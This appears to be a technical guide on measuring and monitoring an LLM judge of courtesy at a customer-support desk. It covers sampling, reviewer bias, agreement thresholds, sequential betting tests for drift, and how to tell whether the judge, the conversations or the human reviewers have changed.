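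No sampling strategy can do better than √(ε / m), even if it uses earlier results to choose the next case, because this doesn't raise the limit on how much information a single label carries about miscalibration. Active sampling can avoid wasting labels on uninformative scores, but rare errors still take many labels to detect.

These results concern calibration, so they don't give the error on the desk's sensitivity. Dividing the passed conversations by score reduces that error only if the judge's scores separate likely misses from unlikely ones. If the 20 misses were spread evenly through the 900 passed conversations, the lowest possible error would stay at 8.1 points.

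A judge could also give very low rudeness scores to a kind of rudeness it fails to detect, such as sarcasm. Sampling by score would then make reviewers less likely to see its worst mistakes. Including a sizeable random sample of clear passes guards against this, even though most of those reviews will find no mistakes.

### One reviewer on many conversations, or several on fewer

The desk could give 300 conversations to one reviewer each or 100 conversations to three. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers. Suppose each label is right with probability q. A majority of three labels is right more often, which increases the expected difference between the classifiers' measured accuracies by a factor of

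1 + 2q(1 − q).

This is never more than 1.5. Labelling three times as many items instead reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so labelling more items is better. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, label quality and budget, and a single label per item was consistently best.

The theorem assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Its conclusion can fail if reviewers' mistakes favour the worse classifier, or if unlabelled items are expensive. Support conversations cost almost nothing to collect, so the result should usually apply when a support desk is choosing between two classifiers.

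Reviewers' mistakes don't cancel out when estimating one judge's sensitivity. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 conversations are discourteous, and each reviewer wrongly passes 10% of the discourteous ones and wrongly fails 2% of the courteous ones. A reviewer would then label about 90 conversations discourteous, including 72 that are and about 18 that are not. If a judge with 75% sensitivity makes mistakes independently of the reviewer, it will have flagged 54 of the 72 and about one of the 18, so its sensitivity would appear to be 61%. More reviews of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. Choi and colleagues give a general correction, but it requires knowing how often the reviewers are wrong.

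With majority labels from three reviewers, the apparent sensitivity is 74%, but the desk can then cover only 100 conversations a week, and the standard error rises to about 16 points. The desk would need fewer readings per conversation if one person reviewed each conversation and two more read only those that the first reviewer called discourteous. With 300 readings, it could cover about 254 conversations and have 23 of them read twice more. The apparent sensitivity is still about 74%, with a standard error of 10 points. The later reviewers should receive these conversations mixed in with their ordinary work, so that they don't know a colleague has objected.

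This calculation assumes that reviewers' lapses are independent of the judge's errors, but both probably have trouble with many of the same borderline replies. The desk also shouldn't recheck only the conversations where the judge and reviewer disagree. That can remove disagreements but would miss cases where both were wrong, so it makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends choosing the number of items and the number of raters per item according to what is being measured. In simulations using ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and other subjective material, more items generally helped to measure how well a model matched the majority, while more raters per item helped to measure how well it matched the range of opinion. The second measure often needed more than ten raters per item, though about 1,000 ratings in total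 could be enough. A desk that wants to know what share of people would object to a reply therefore needs a small panel study as well as its weekly sample.

A later simulation makes the advice on majority labels less certain. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish two simulated models. For accuracy against the majority label, the best number of raters per item was 1 on toxic comments, 40 on chatbot safety and 100 on a set of offensive texts rated in 21 countries. Where people are closely divided, the majority may change from one small panel to the next, which might explain the larger numbers.

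Pandita and colleagues also found that analysts overstate their certainty when they ignore that the same people rate many items. In the toxicity data, the same raters graded batches of 20 comments. Once the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

The desk has the same problem if two people do all the reviewing, because one strict reviewer can shift half the results. A standard formula multiplies the variance of an average by

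1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of conversations per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same reviewer. With 150 conversations each and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is 2.5 times as large, and 300 reviews tell the desk about as much as 120 independent ones. With six reviewers reading 50 conversations each, they are worth about 200. Spreading the work among more people costs little, apart from training them.

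### Hiding the judge's verdict

Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines with any of 20 themes that applied. Five people labelled each quotation. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels and could reject them.

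The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when people saw no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in plain text, although its labels were identical in both comparisons.

The suggestions didn't save time either. People spent 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though some of the increase may be due to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers, so asking reviewers whether the judge had influenced them would be a poor way to find out.

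Trained reviewers may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, and a single verdict on courtesy is simpler than choosing among 20 themes. But even a much weaker effect could hide a serious fault. If reviewers at the desk saw the judge's verdict and adopted it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the original judge's sensitivity would appear to be 89% instead of 75%. After the unnoticed change, the judge's true sensitivity is 50%, but the desk would measure 69%. The desk might mistake that for normal weekly variation in a judge whose true sensitivity was 75%.

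Showing the verdict afterwards can be useful, because people overlook things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for speakers' characteristics in several languages, examined cases where people and a language model had disagreed. Compared with an expert's final labels, the original annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but for most labels they missed many of the cases, often around half. In several instances the model had found examples they missed.

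*RITE* (2026), a study of AI agents in online shopping, used a two-stage procedure that a support desk could copy. Three people labelled each of 100 runs, and the system locked their answers before revealing the automatic labels and the reasons for them. The researchers treated the blind answers as the main test of the automatic labels and reported agreement after the reveal only as additional evidence. A reviewer's second answer could help the desk identify missed facts or unclear rules, but the analyst should calculate sensitivity from the first answer.

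The desk should also hide each conversation's score and the pile it came from, and shuffle the order. A reviewer who knows that a batch contains only flagged conversations can guess the judge's verdict on all of them.

### Fresh samples and a fixed set

A fresh sample of each week's conversations measures how well the judge handles its current work, including new products and new kinds of complaint. But the conversations differ from week to week, which adds random variation. If sensitivity fell from 75% to 50%, the standard error of the difference between two weekly samples would be about 13 points, so this real drop of 25 points would be less than two standard errors.

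An anchor set removes this variation because the judge rescores the same conversations at intervals against the same reference labels. The desk could build one from ten weeks of random samples, which would include about 240 discourteous conversations. If the judge used to flag 180 of these and now flags 120, the judge has changed. Rescoring needs no more human reading, so the desk can repeat it as often as it likes.

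The desk cannot use the anchor set to find problems with products launched after the set was assembled, or to check whether today's reviewers would still agree with the old labels. A fresh sample covers newer products and current reviewers' judgements. But if measured agreement falls on a fresh sample, the cause could be the judge, the conversations or the reviewers, so the desk needs the anchor set as well.

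The desk also has to keep drawing fresh samples after a good result. Wang estimates how long a calibration measurement stays useful by dividing the acceptable error by the rate of drift. By this method, if the desk can tolerate an error of five points in sensitivity and the true figure is falling by one point a week, a measurement is out of date after five weeks, even if it was exact at first.

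## Setting the threshold that triggers recalibration

Each new sample gives the desk an updated estimate of how well its judge matches the reviewers. The desk then has to decide how poor the match must be to justify recalibration. It can use a conventional threshold, compare the judge with its reviewers, or work out how much harm the judge's mistakes do.

### Conventional cut-offs

The best-known scale for kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They labelled values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis in 218 patients. They did not claim that any band was good enough for a particular use.

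The scale's labels aren't a good trigger because they can change with the share of discourteous conversations, even when the judge stays the same. The desk's original judge has a "substantial" kappa of 0.63 when 8% of conversations are discourteous, but it would have only a "fair" kappa of 0.37 if 2% were. A handbook from AgreeStat defends the scale because researchers have long found it useful, which may justify the labels but not their use as a trigger. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* takes the more sensible view that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

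Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.800 for alpha come from content analysis, in which trained observers code texts so that researchers can draw conclusions from them. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, write that such conclusions can be trusted only once the data have proved reliable. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, summarises Krippendorff's 2019 advice. Researchers should reject data with an alpha below 0.667, can usually rely on data at 0.800 or above, and should be stricter if the result could endanger lives. Krippendorff had proposed the lower figure very cautiously in 1980, and by 2004 he considered even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

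Many expert judgements of tone would fail this standard. Across the 21 questions about empathy that Kumar and colleagues studied, the experts' median alpha was 0.55. Kumar and colleagues therefore used the experts' median weighted kappa, 0.58, as the threshold for high agreement, and the model exceeded it on 15 questions. This threshold is more realistic than one borrowed from elsewhere, but a single figure is too easy for some questions and too hard for others. They also used the experts' agreement on each question as a separate benchmark.

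A target of 80% or 85% raw agreement, though easy to explain, is nearly useless for a rare fault because a judge that never flags anything would meet it at the support desk.

### Netflix's comparison with human raters

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that varies with human disagreement. Netflix uses LLM judges to check short messages explaining why it has recommended a title. Each week it samples about 300 explanations, in fixed proportions, from those it served without revision, those it served after a rewrite, and those it dropped because they kept failing. The sample favours newer titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label.

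Netflix then scores the judge and each rater against the majority labels. It raises an alert if

M(J) < mean(M(H)) − 2 sd(M(H)),

where M(J) is the judge's score, M(H) is the set of raters' scores, and sd is the standard deviation across raters. There are three scores: the share of bad explanations rejected, the share of good ones accepted, and the share of bad ones that the judge rejected for the same reason as the people did. Netflix applies the rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles. An alert on any score leads to retuning of the judge's instructions, which a person must approve before use.

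A threshold based on the standard deviation of human ratings suits a judge of tone because a week of difficult cases doesn't automatically trigger recalibration. When people disagree more, the standard deviation rises, so the judge can differ further from their ratings before it crosses the threshold.

The rule never fired during a five-week test involving tens of millions of Netflix members. This could mean that the judge was good or that the rule was too loose to catch a bad one, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic response has not yet been needed in live service. The weekly reading did find problems that the scores could miss, such as explanations that met every requirement but still sounded odd.

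A support desk that copied the rule with only three reviewers would have a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If their sensitivities were 84%, 85% and 86%, the judge would need at least 83%. If they were 75%, 85% and 95%, it would need only 65%, although the average is 85% in both cases. If the judge's score and the three reviewers' scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the judge would fall below the threshold 11% of the time on each measure, compared with about 2% if the desk knew the true average and standard deviation.

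The rule also favours the raters, because each rater's own verdict counts towards the majority. In the earlier example of three reviewers who each give the usual verdict 80% of the time, a reviewer matches the panel's majority on 84% of conversations, while an equally reliable judge matches it on only 74%.

Careless reviewing can make the rule far too lenient. Suppose one of the three reviewers stops reading and passes everything. A conversation then gets a "discourteous" majority only if both of the others object, so the three reviewers' sensitivities are 100%, 100% and 0%. The average is 67% and the standard deviation is 58 points, which puts the threshold below zero, so even a judge that never flagged anything would not trigger recalibration on this measure.

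The desk can reduce these problems by estimating the standard deviation from several weeks of data, scoring each reviewer only against colleagues' verdicts, and setting a minimum sensitivity that applies however much reviewers disagree. If it samples by the judge's verdict, as Netflix does, it also has to weight the reviews, or the judge's sensitivity will look too high compared with the reviewers'.

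### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) have at least three people label a sample, typically of 50 to 100 items. The analyst sets one person aside, so that no rater is compared with a majority that includes them, and checks for each item whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining raters. ρf is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρh is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.

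The model beats that person if a statistical test shows that

ρf > ρh − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. The analyst repeats this for every rater, corrects for having run several tests, and passes the model if it beats at least half of them.

For example, suppose the judge does better than one reviewer on 6 of 100 conversations, worse on 10 and equally well on 84. Then ρf is 0.90 and ρh is 0.94. The reviewer is slightly ahead, but with an allowance of 0.15 the judge only has to exceed 0.79, which it does by a statistically significant margin.

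Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In their experiments, models failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3. An allowance is easier to interpret than a cut-off for kappa, but somebody still has to choose it, and that choice largely determines whether a model passes.

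At least one of the six models they tested passed on nine of the ten datasets, in some cases only with a better prompt. One dataset is close to the desk's problem, because in it experts assessed emotional support that language models had offered to queer teenagers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each beat three of the four experts and passed, while the other four models failed. When the researchers tested ten aspects of support separately, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other aspects. The aspects on which models did poorly often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. These models date from 2024, so the pass rates matter less now than the case for testing each quality separately.

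The basic test is unsuitable for a rare fault. If only 8% of conversations are discourteous, a judge that never flags anything can trail a reviewer by at most about 0.08, so with enough conversations it will pass with an allowance of 0.15. Calderon and colleagues got a similar result when they tested ratings of whether summaries were factually consistent. People had given the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral, a small model that also usually gave top marks, matched them most closely by the test's measure. Across all aspects of the summaries, its correlation with human scores was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the labels to correct for this imbalance, and the desk would need to do so.

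A newer version also removes the need for the same people to label every item, which would suit a desk whose reviewers work different shifts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly resample the items, draw three human verdicts for each, and replace one of the three with the model's verdict. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. With three verdicts per item, alpha may fall by up to

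0.1 × (1 − human alpha),

and the model passes if it stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the resamples. If the desk's reviewers have an alpha of 0.60, the allowance is 0.04. Replacing one of them with a judge that never flags anything would reduce alpha to about 0.28, so that judge would fail.

Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions on one image dataset because its correct labels were known. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

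Both tests require evidence that a model is good enough, so a model can fail just because the sample is small. In Omar and colleagues' simulations with 100 items, 12% of models that were more accurate than the human raters failed. Two-way verdicts, such as courteous or discourteous, need more items than tasks with more categories. The tests are therefore better for approving a judge before launch or after a repair than for deciding that a judge already in use has broken.

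### Pricing the two kinds of mistake

Missing a rude reply and wrongly flagging a polite one rarely do equal harm. When Netflix tunes its judges, it weights the share of bad explanations caught three times as heavily as the share of good ones accepted. A bad explanation that the judge misses reaches members, while a good one that it rejects is only rewritten or dropped. At a support desk, a wrongful flag may reduce somebody's pay, so it is not clearly the less harmful error.

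Suppose the desk estimates that a missed rude reply costs $10 on average, mainly because some customers leave, and a false accusation costs $4 in appeals and supervisors' time.

| Each week | Original judge | Changed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missed rude replies | 400 | 800 |
| Cost of misses | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Wrongful flags | 800 | 200 |
| Cost of wrongful flags | $3,200 | $800 |
| Total | $7,200 | $8,800 |

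If a repair costs $9,600 and its benefits last about eight weeks, it has to save at least $1,200 a week. Assuming a repair would restore the original judge's performance, the desk should recalibrate when mistakes cost more than $8,400 a week. The changed judge exceeds that threshold. If specificity stays at 95.7%, each point of sensitivity lost adds 16 misses and $160 a week, so mistakes reach $8,400 a week when sensitivity falls to 67.5%.

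The change adds 400 misses and removes 600 wrongful flags, so it does harm only if a miss costs more than 1.5 times as much as a wrongful flag. If a wrongful flag cost $8, the change would be an improvement, lowering the total weekly cost from $10,400 to $9,600.

The $4 estimate covers only the company's expenses. The desk should also include the harm to a worker who loses a bonus or receives an undeserved warning. All these dollar figures are guesses, so it makes sense to try a range of them. But managers and staff can argue about whether $4 is fair more easily than they can about a kappa of 0.60.

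### Why one low estimate is a poor trigger

Even a well-chosen threshold causes false alarms if the desk compares it with a single estimate. Suppose the cut-off for kappa is 0.60 and the original judge's true kappa is still 0.63. With 300 random reviews, the standard error is about 0.08, so the estimate will fall below 0.60 in roughly a third of weeks. The cost estimate has the same problem. Its standard error is about $1,800 a week, so the original judge would appear to cost more than $8,400 in about a quarter of weeks.

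A confidence bound allows for this uncertainty. The desk can wait until it is 95% confident that the true kappa is below 0.60, which requires an estimate below about

0.60 − 1.64 × 0.08 = 0.47.

The table shows approximately how often different rules would sound an alarm, including two that apply a 95% confidence bound to sensitivity.

| Rule | Original judge | Changed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated kappa below 0.60, one week | 33% | 54% |
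| Estimated kappa below 0.47, one week | 2% | 10% |
| 95% confident that sensitivity is below 67.5%, one week | Under 1% | 50% |
| 95% confident that sensitivity is below 67.5%, four weeks combined | Under 0.1% | 96% |

The bound on kappa prevents most false alarms but also misses the damage in about nine weeks out of ten, because the change barely affects kappa. Sensitivity works much better because it measures what went wrong. Combining four weeks of reviews makes the rule dependable, but it can then take up to a month before all the reviews come from the changed judge. The desk would also need a similar rule for specificity, or it could miss a rise in false accusations.

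An analyst can use bootstrapping to calculate an upper bound without a special formula. A computer draws 300 reviews at random from the 300 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After a thousand repetitions, the upper bound is the value that 95% of the results fall below. If the original sample was split by verdict, the computer should resample within each verdict group and keep the weights.

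The desk also has to decide which mistake the bound should guard against. ATLAS.ti reports that Krippendorff recommends a significance level of 0.05 to reduce the risk of accepting unreliable data. Applied here, that would mean requiring 95% confidence that the judge's kappa is above 0.60, which takes an estimate of at least 0.73. The original judge would reach that estimate in only about one week in nine. Such a strict test is reasonable before a judge first affects anyone's pay, but as a weekly trigger it would keep the team recalibrating a judge that hadn't changed.

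Estimates between 0.47 and 0.73 are inconclusive. If an estimate is low in that range, the desk can review more conversations, which usually takes less work than a repair. Even with a confidence bound, weekly checks will eventually produce a false alarm.

### Separate thresholds for customer groups

A judge can do well on average and still fail for one group of customers. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers combined all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. These groups were made up of raters, so a desk whose reviewers are all alike could not find such a problem just by sorting its conversations by customer.

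The desk can set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for each language or product, but not a minimum kappa, because kappa varies with the share of discourteous replies. A shortage of Korean reviews does not justify a lower minimum for Korean than for English. It should affect only how long the desk waits for evidence.

Checking many groups also increases the chance of a false alarm. If 13 independent groups each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for the total number of comparisons. This correction makes a real failure in a small group harder to detect, so the desk should choose a few groups in advance and give each enough reviews.

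### When reviewers fall below the cut-off

Suppose the desk requires a kappa of 0.60 from its judge, but its reviewers reach only 0.45 with one another. Recalibrating the judge would be premature, because the team would be fitting it to labels that might change with a different panel. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would stop the alerts, but the reviewers would still disagree.

The desk should first check whether kappa is low only because the sample contains few discourteous conversations. If reviewers often disagree even in a sample with more such conversations, the desk should rewrite the unclear rules, hold a calibration session and measure agreement again on new conversations. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that when a model fails and human disagreement is high, the guidelines may be unclear or the raters unsuitable. Meanwhile, the desk can still check the judge against conversations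 on which several reviewers independently agreed, since a judge that misses obvious insults needs repair however much people disagree about curt replies.

Thresholds that adjust to human disagreement also need a minimum level of human agreement. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, because the allowance for disagreement had grown so large. They recommend using their test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. An alpha of 0.2 shows that raters agree more than chance would predict, but it is a very weak basis for reducing anyone's pay.

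If trained reviewers still disagree after the desk has clarified its rules, the remaining disagreement is probably a matter of taste. The desk can then have the judge predict the share of reviewers who would object to that item, instead of passing or failing it. Recalibration would be triggered when the error in that prediction exceeds a set limit, and the desk can measure this error even when its reviewers disagree.

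## Watching agreement over time without constant false alarms

A desk that checks its judge every week runs 52 tests a year. If each test uses a new sample and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a judge that never changes has a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in the year. The desk can test even more often with the anchor set, because the judge can re-score it every day.

### Why repeated tests go wrong

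An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the analyst decides in advance how much data to collect and tests it once. Testing again after each new label and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate, because each test is another chance for a false alarm.

*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's finding that testing accumulating medical trial data ten times raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) gives a rate of 26.1% for a website experiment that an analyst tests after every observation, up to 150. With no limit on the amount of data, the rate reaches 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

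A stricter threshold works if the analyst knows how many tests there will be. McPherson calculated that ten tests, each at a significance level of 1.07%, keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. But a support desk plans to monitor its judge for as long as the judge is in use, so it doesn't know the number of tests in advance.

### Betting that the judge has changed

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and a large profit is unlikely, so a large profit is evidence of a change.

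The original judge flagged 180 of the 240 discourteous conversations in the desk's anchor set, so its normal miss rate is 25%. The desk can bet that the current judge misses more often. Several times a day, it picks one of the 240 at random and has the current judge score it again. A miss multiplies the stake by 1.75, and a catch multiplies it by 0.75. The desk raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

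While the miss rate is 25%, the expected multiplier is

0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1.

The expected stake therefore stays at 1, however many bets the gambler makes. If she stops on reaching 20, her chance of getting there can't be more than 1 in 20, or her expected stake would exceed 1. So an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, whether the desk checks the stake every hour or every month. This is Ville's inequality. Setting the alarm at 100 would lower the limit to 1%.

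If the miss rate rises to 50%, the stake tends to grow. Because the gains multiply, it is easiest to follow the logarithm of the stake, which rises on average by

0.5 × ln 1.75 + 0.5 × ln 0.75 = 0.136

with each re-score. The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so the alarm comes after about 22 re-scores on average. (The exact average is nearer 24, because the last miss usually takes the stake past 20.) At ten re-scores a day, that is two or three days.

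Both multipliers come from a formula that Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use for changes in an average. For this desk it is

1 + λ(x − 0.25),

where x is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and λ is the size of the bet, here 1. The odds stay fair for any λ from 0 to 4, provided the desk chooses it before seeing the result.

The best λ depends on the size of the change. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the stake grows fastest when each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result after the suspected change divided by its normal probability. For a miss rate of 50%, the ideal multipliers are 2 and 0.67, which would sound the alarm only about one re-score sooner. But if the miss rate rose to 35%, the desk's bet would take more than 300 re-scores on average, compared with about 120 for a bet designed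 for that change. If it rose only to 30%, the stake would tend to shrink, and the alarm would probably never sound. A desk that doesn't know how large a change to expect can divide its stake among several bets and add up the results.

The 5% limit also depends on the normal miss rate being right. Some judges give different verdicts on the same conversation between runs, so the desk should score the whole anchor set several times before it starts betting. The desk also needs a second process, using courteous anchors, to detect a rise in wrongful flags. Setting both alarms at 40 keeps the combined chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

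### Changes that come late

The average of 22 re-scores is for a judge that has already changed when the betting starts. While the judge is normal, the stake typically shrinks by about 7% with each re-score. After 100 re-scores it is typically about 0.0005, and if the judge then began missing half the anchors, it would take about 78 more re-scores to raise the alarm.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by topping the stake up to 1 before each bet if it has fallen lower:

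new stake = multiplier × max(old stake, 1).

The top-ups give the gambler money that was not won by betting, so the 5% limit no longer holds and a false alarm will eventually happen. An alarm level of A guarantees that the average wait for a false alarm is at least A re-scores, so a level of 20 would be far too low. At 1,000, the desk would detect a rise to a 50% miss rate about 50 re-scores after the rise, whenever it happened. With 70 re-scores a week, the average wait for a false alarm would be at least 14 weeks. Raising the level to 7,000 would extend this minimum to 100 weeks and delay detection by only about 14 re-scores.

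Saha and Ramdas also describe a way to keep the lifetime limit by dividing the original stake among all the dates on which a change might begin, but detection then takes longer the later the change comes. The version with top-ups seems better for a judge that will be in use for years, because a false alarm takes little work to check. The desk can re-score all 240 discourteous anchors at once and see whether the judge still flags about 180.

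### The "Who Drifted" experiments

An alarm about falling quality can mean that the work got worse or that the judge became harsher. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a way to tell these apart using 1,498 replies from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, all of which people had already graded. The main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 items from each collection, with any change starting at item 300, and ran two betting processes on every stream.

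The main process monitored the replies or summaries for a fall in quality. A cheap model scored every item, and the main judge scored a random 30%. The second process used 200 anchors with fixed human labels. After every five items, the judge re-scored a randomly chosen anchor, and the process used a betting test to check whether the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels had changed in either direction. Because the anchors and their labels stay the same, this gap can change only if the judge changes, not if the replies get worse.

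A harsher judge can set off both processes, so the order and timing of the alarms matter. Li's rule blames the judge if

T(anchors) ≤ T(main) + W,

where each T is the item at which that process raised its alarm and W is a waiting period called the guard window. If the main process raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet throughout the guard window, the rule blames the AI system that produced the work. When both the judge and the system have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because a team cannot trust the main alarm until it has checked the judge.

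Li first tested a real version change by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. No average score moved by more than 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all the movement was upwards. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. Half the detections on replies came within 498 items, or about 100 re-scored anchors, and half of those on summaries came within 555 items. (A separate table in the paper gives 97% for the replies, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.) The rule never attributed the change to the system, but this was an easy test because the main process looked only for falling scores and the new judge was more lenient.

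In the harder test, the judge was still the same model, but Li told it to grade strictly and choose the lower score when in doubt. Li ran this 120 times on each collection, and in half the runs the system also got worse. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the fault to the system in 29 runs on replies and 5 on summaries. With 300 items, those counts fell to 10 and 0. A longer window delays the verdict when the system really is at fault, but doesn't increase the risk of wrongly attributing the fault to the judge.

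Li also ran two older methods on the anchor scores. The first, which Li calls the industry default, repeats a z-test on a rolling window after every observation. The second, the Page–Hinkley detector, needs a set of unchanged streams to set its threshold.

| | Replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: betting process | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms: rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |
| False alarms: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% |
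| Version change detected: betting process | 97% | 83% |
| Version change detected: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 40% |

The z-test's quick detections are of little use because it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 runs on replies and 10 of the 60 on summaries.

The method failed when there were too few anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-score for every 20 items, it detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the main process usually raised its alarm long before the anchors did. The rule then wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 48 of 60 runs on replies and 58 of 60 on summaries, although only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and one re-score for every five items, it made this mistake in no runs on replies and 5 on summaries.

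Those tests changed both the number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring, but frequency matters by itself. With 200 anchors and the strict judge, re-scoring every 20 items instead of every five increased the typical delay on replies from 430 items to 830.

Li's data are assistant replies and summaries that people had graded for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and coherence. They include no customer-service conversations or courtesy labels, so the detection rates may be quite different for a judge of tone, though the reasoning about frozen labels should still apply. Li's anchor process combines all topics, which makes it less sensitive to a judge that has changed on only one of them. This weakness may matter more for tone, since a judge that stopped recognising sarcasm might barely affect the overall miss rate.

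The support desk could use the same rule when its share of flagged conversations halves and it is unclear whether the judge or the agents' manners changed. At 70 re-scores a week, a judge that had begun to miss half the discourteous anchors would almost certainly trigger an alarm within two weeks. If there has been no alarm by then, a change of that size in the judge is very unlikely to explain the drop.

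### How new versions differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three judge models on the same machine-learning research proposals and found that the newer version was not consistently stricter, although teams often expect it to be. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by nearly half a standard deviation.

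Mistral-Small 3.2 did worse, giving 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set the same score, so it could hardly distinguish good ones from bad. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so a manager who checked the judge by reading a few of them would probably have missed the problem. It still distinguished good from bad in code reviews, so a supplier's general benchmark may not reveal a fault that affects one kind of work.

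Average scores alone are therefore not enough. If the desk's judge produces a score before its verdict, the desk should also check that the scores are still spread out and the anchors are still in roughly the same order.

### Three causes of falling agreement

Agreement can also fall when the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on German and English online-shopping conversations that people had scored for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores partway through each stream. In one setup, the typical error of a judge based on Gemma 4 rose from 0.34 to 1.04 points on a five-point scale, even though its model and prompt had not changed. With another prompt, the same model's error barely rose. The first prompt may have fitted the earlier conversations too closely, but the paper does not establish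 this.

They also tested a trigger that updated the prompt whenever the average error over the latest 20 or 50 conversations was too high. The shorter window usually gave a lower overall error but required more frequent updates. The experiment supplied an immediate human score for every conversation, which no support desk could afford.

The reviewers may also have changed their standard, either deliberately or through criteria drift. In the table, each of the three reasons lowers the judge's sensitivity on fresh samples from 75% to 50%. In the last column, reviewers have become stricter and now fail 60 of every 920 replies they used to pass. The judge flags only 10 of those 60, so it catches 70 of the 140 replies the reviewers now call discourteous.

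| | Judge changed | Conversations changed | Human standard changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on fresh samples | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Discourteous anchors the judge flags, of 240 | 120 | 180 | 180 |
| Old "courteous" conversations that reviewers now fail, of 200 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| What identifies the cause | Re-scoring the anchors | A fall on fresh samples while the other two checks stay normal | Blind re-grading of old conversations |

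A change in the conversations shows up only in fresh samples. The desk identifies it by ruling out the other causes, which makes it the least certain diagnosis. Reviewers should therefore look for something that explains it, such as a new product or a new kind of complaint among the judge's misses.

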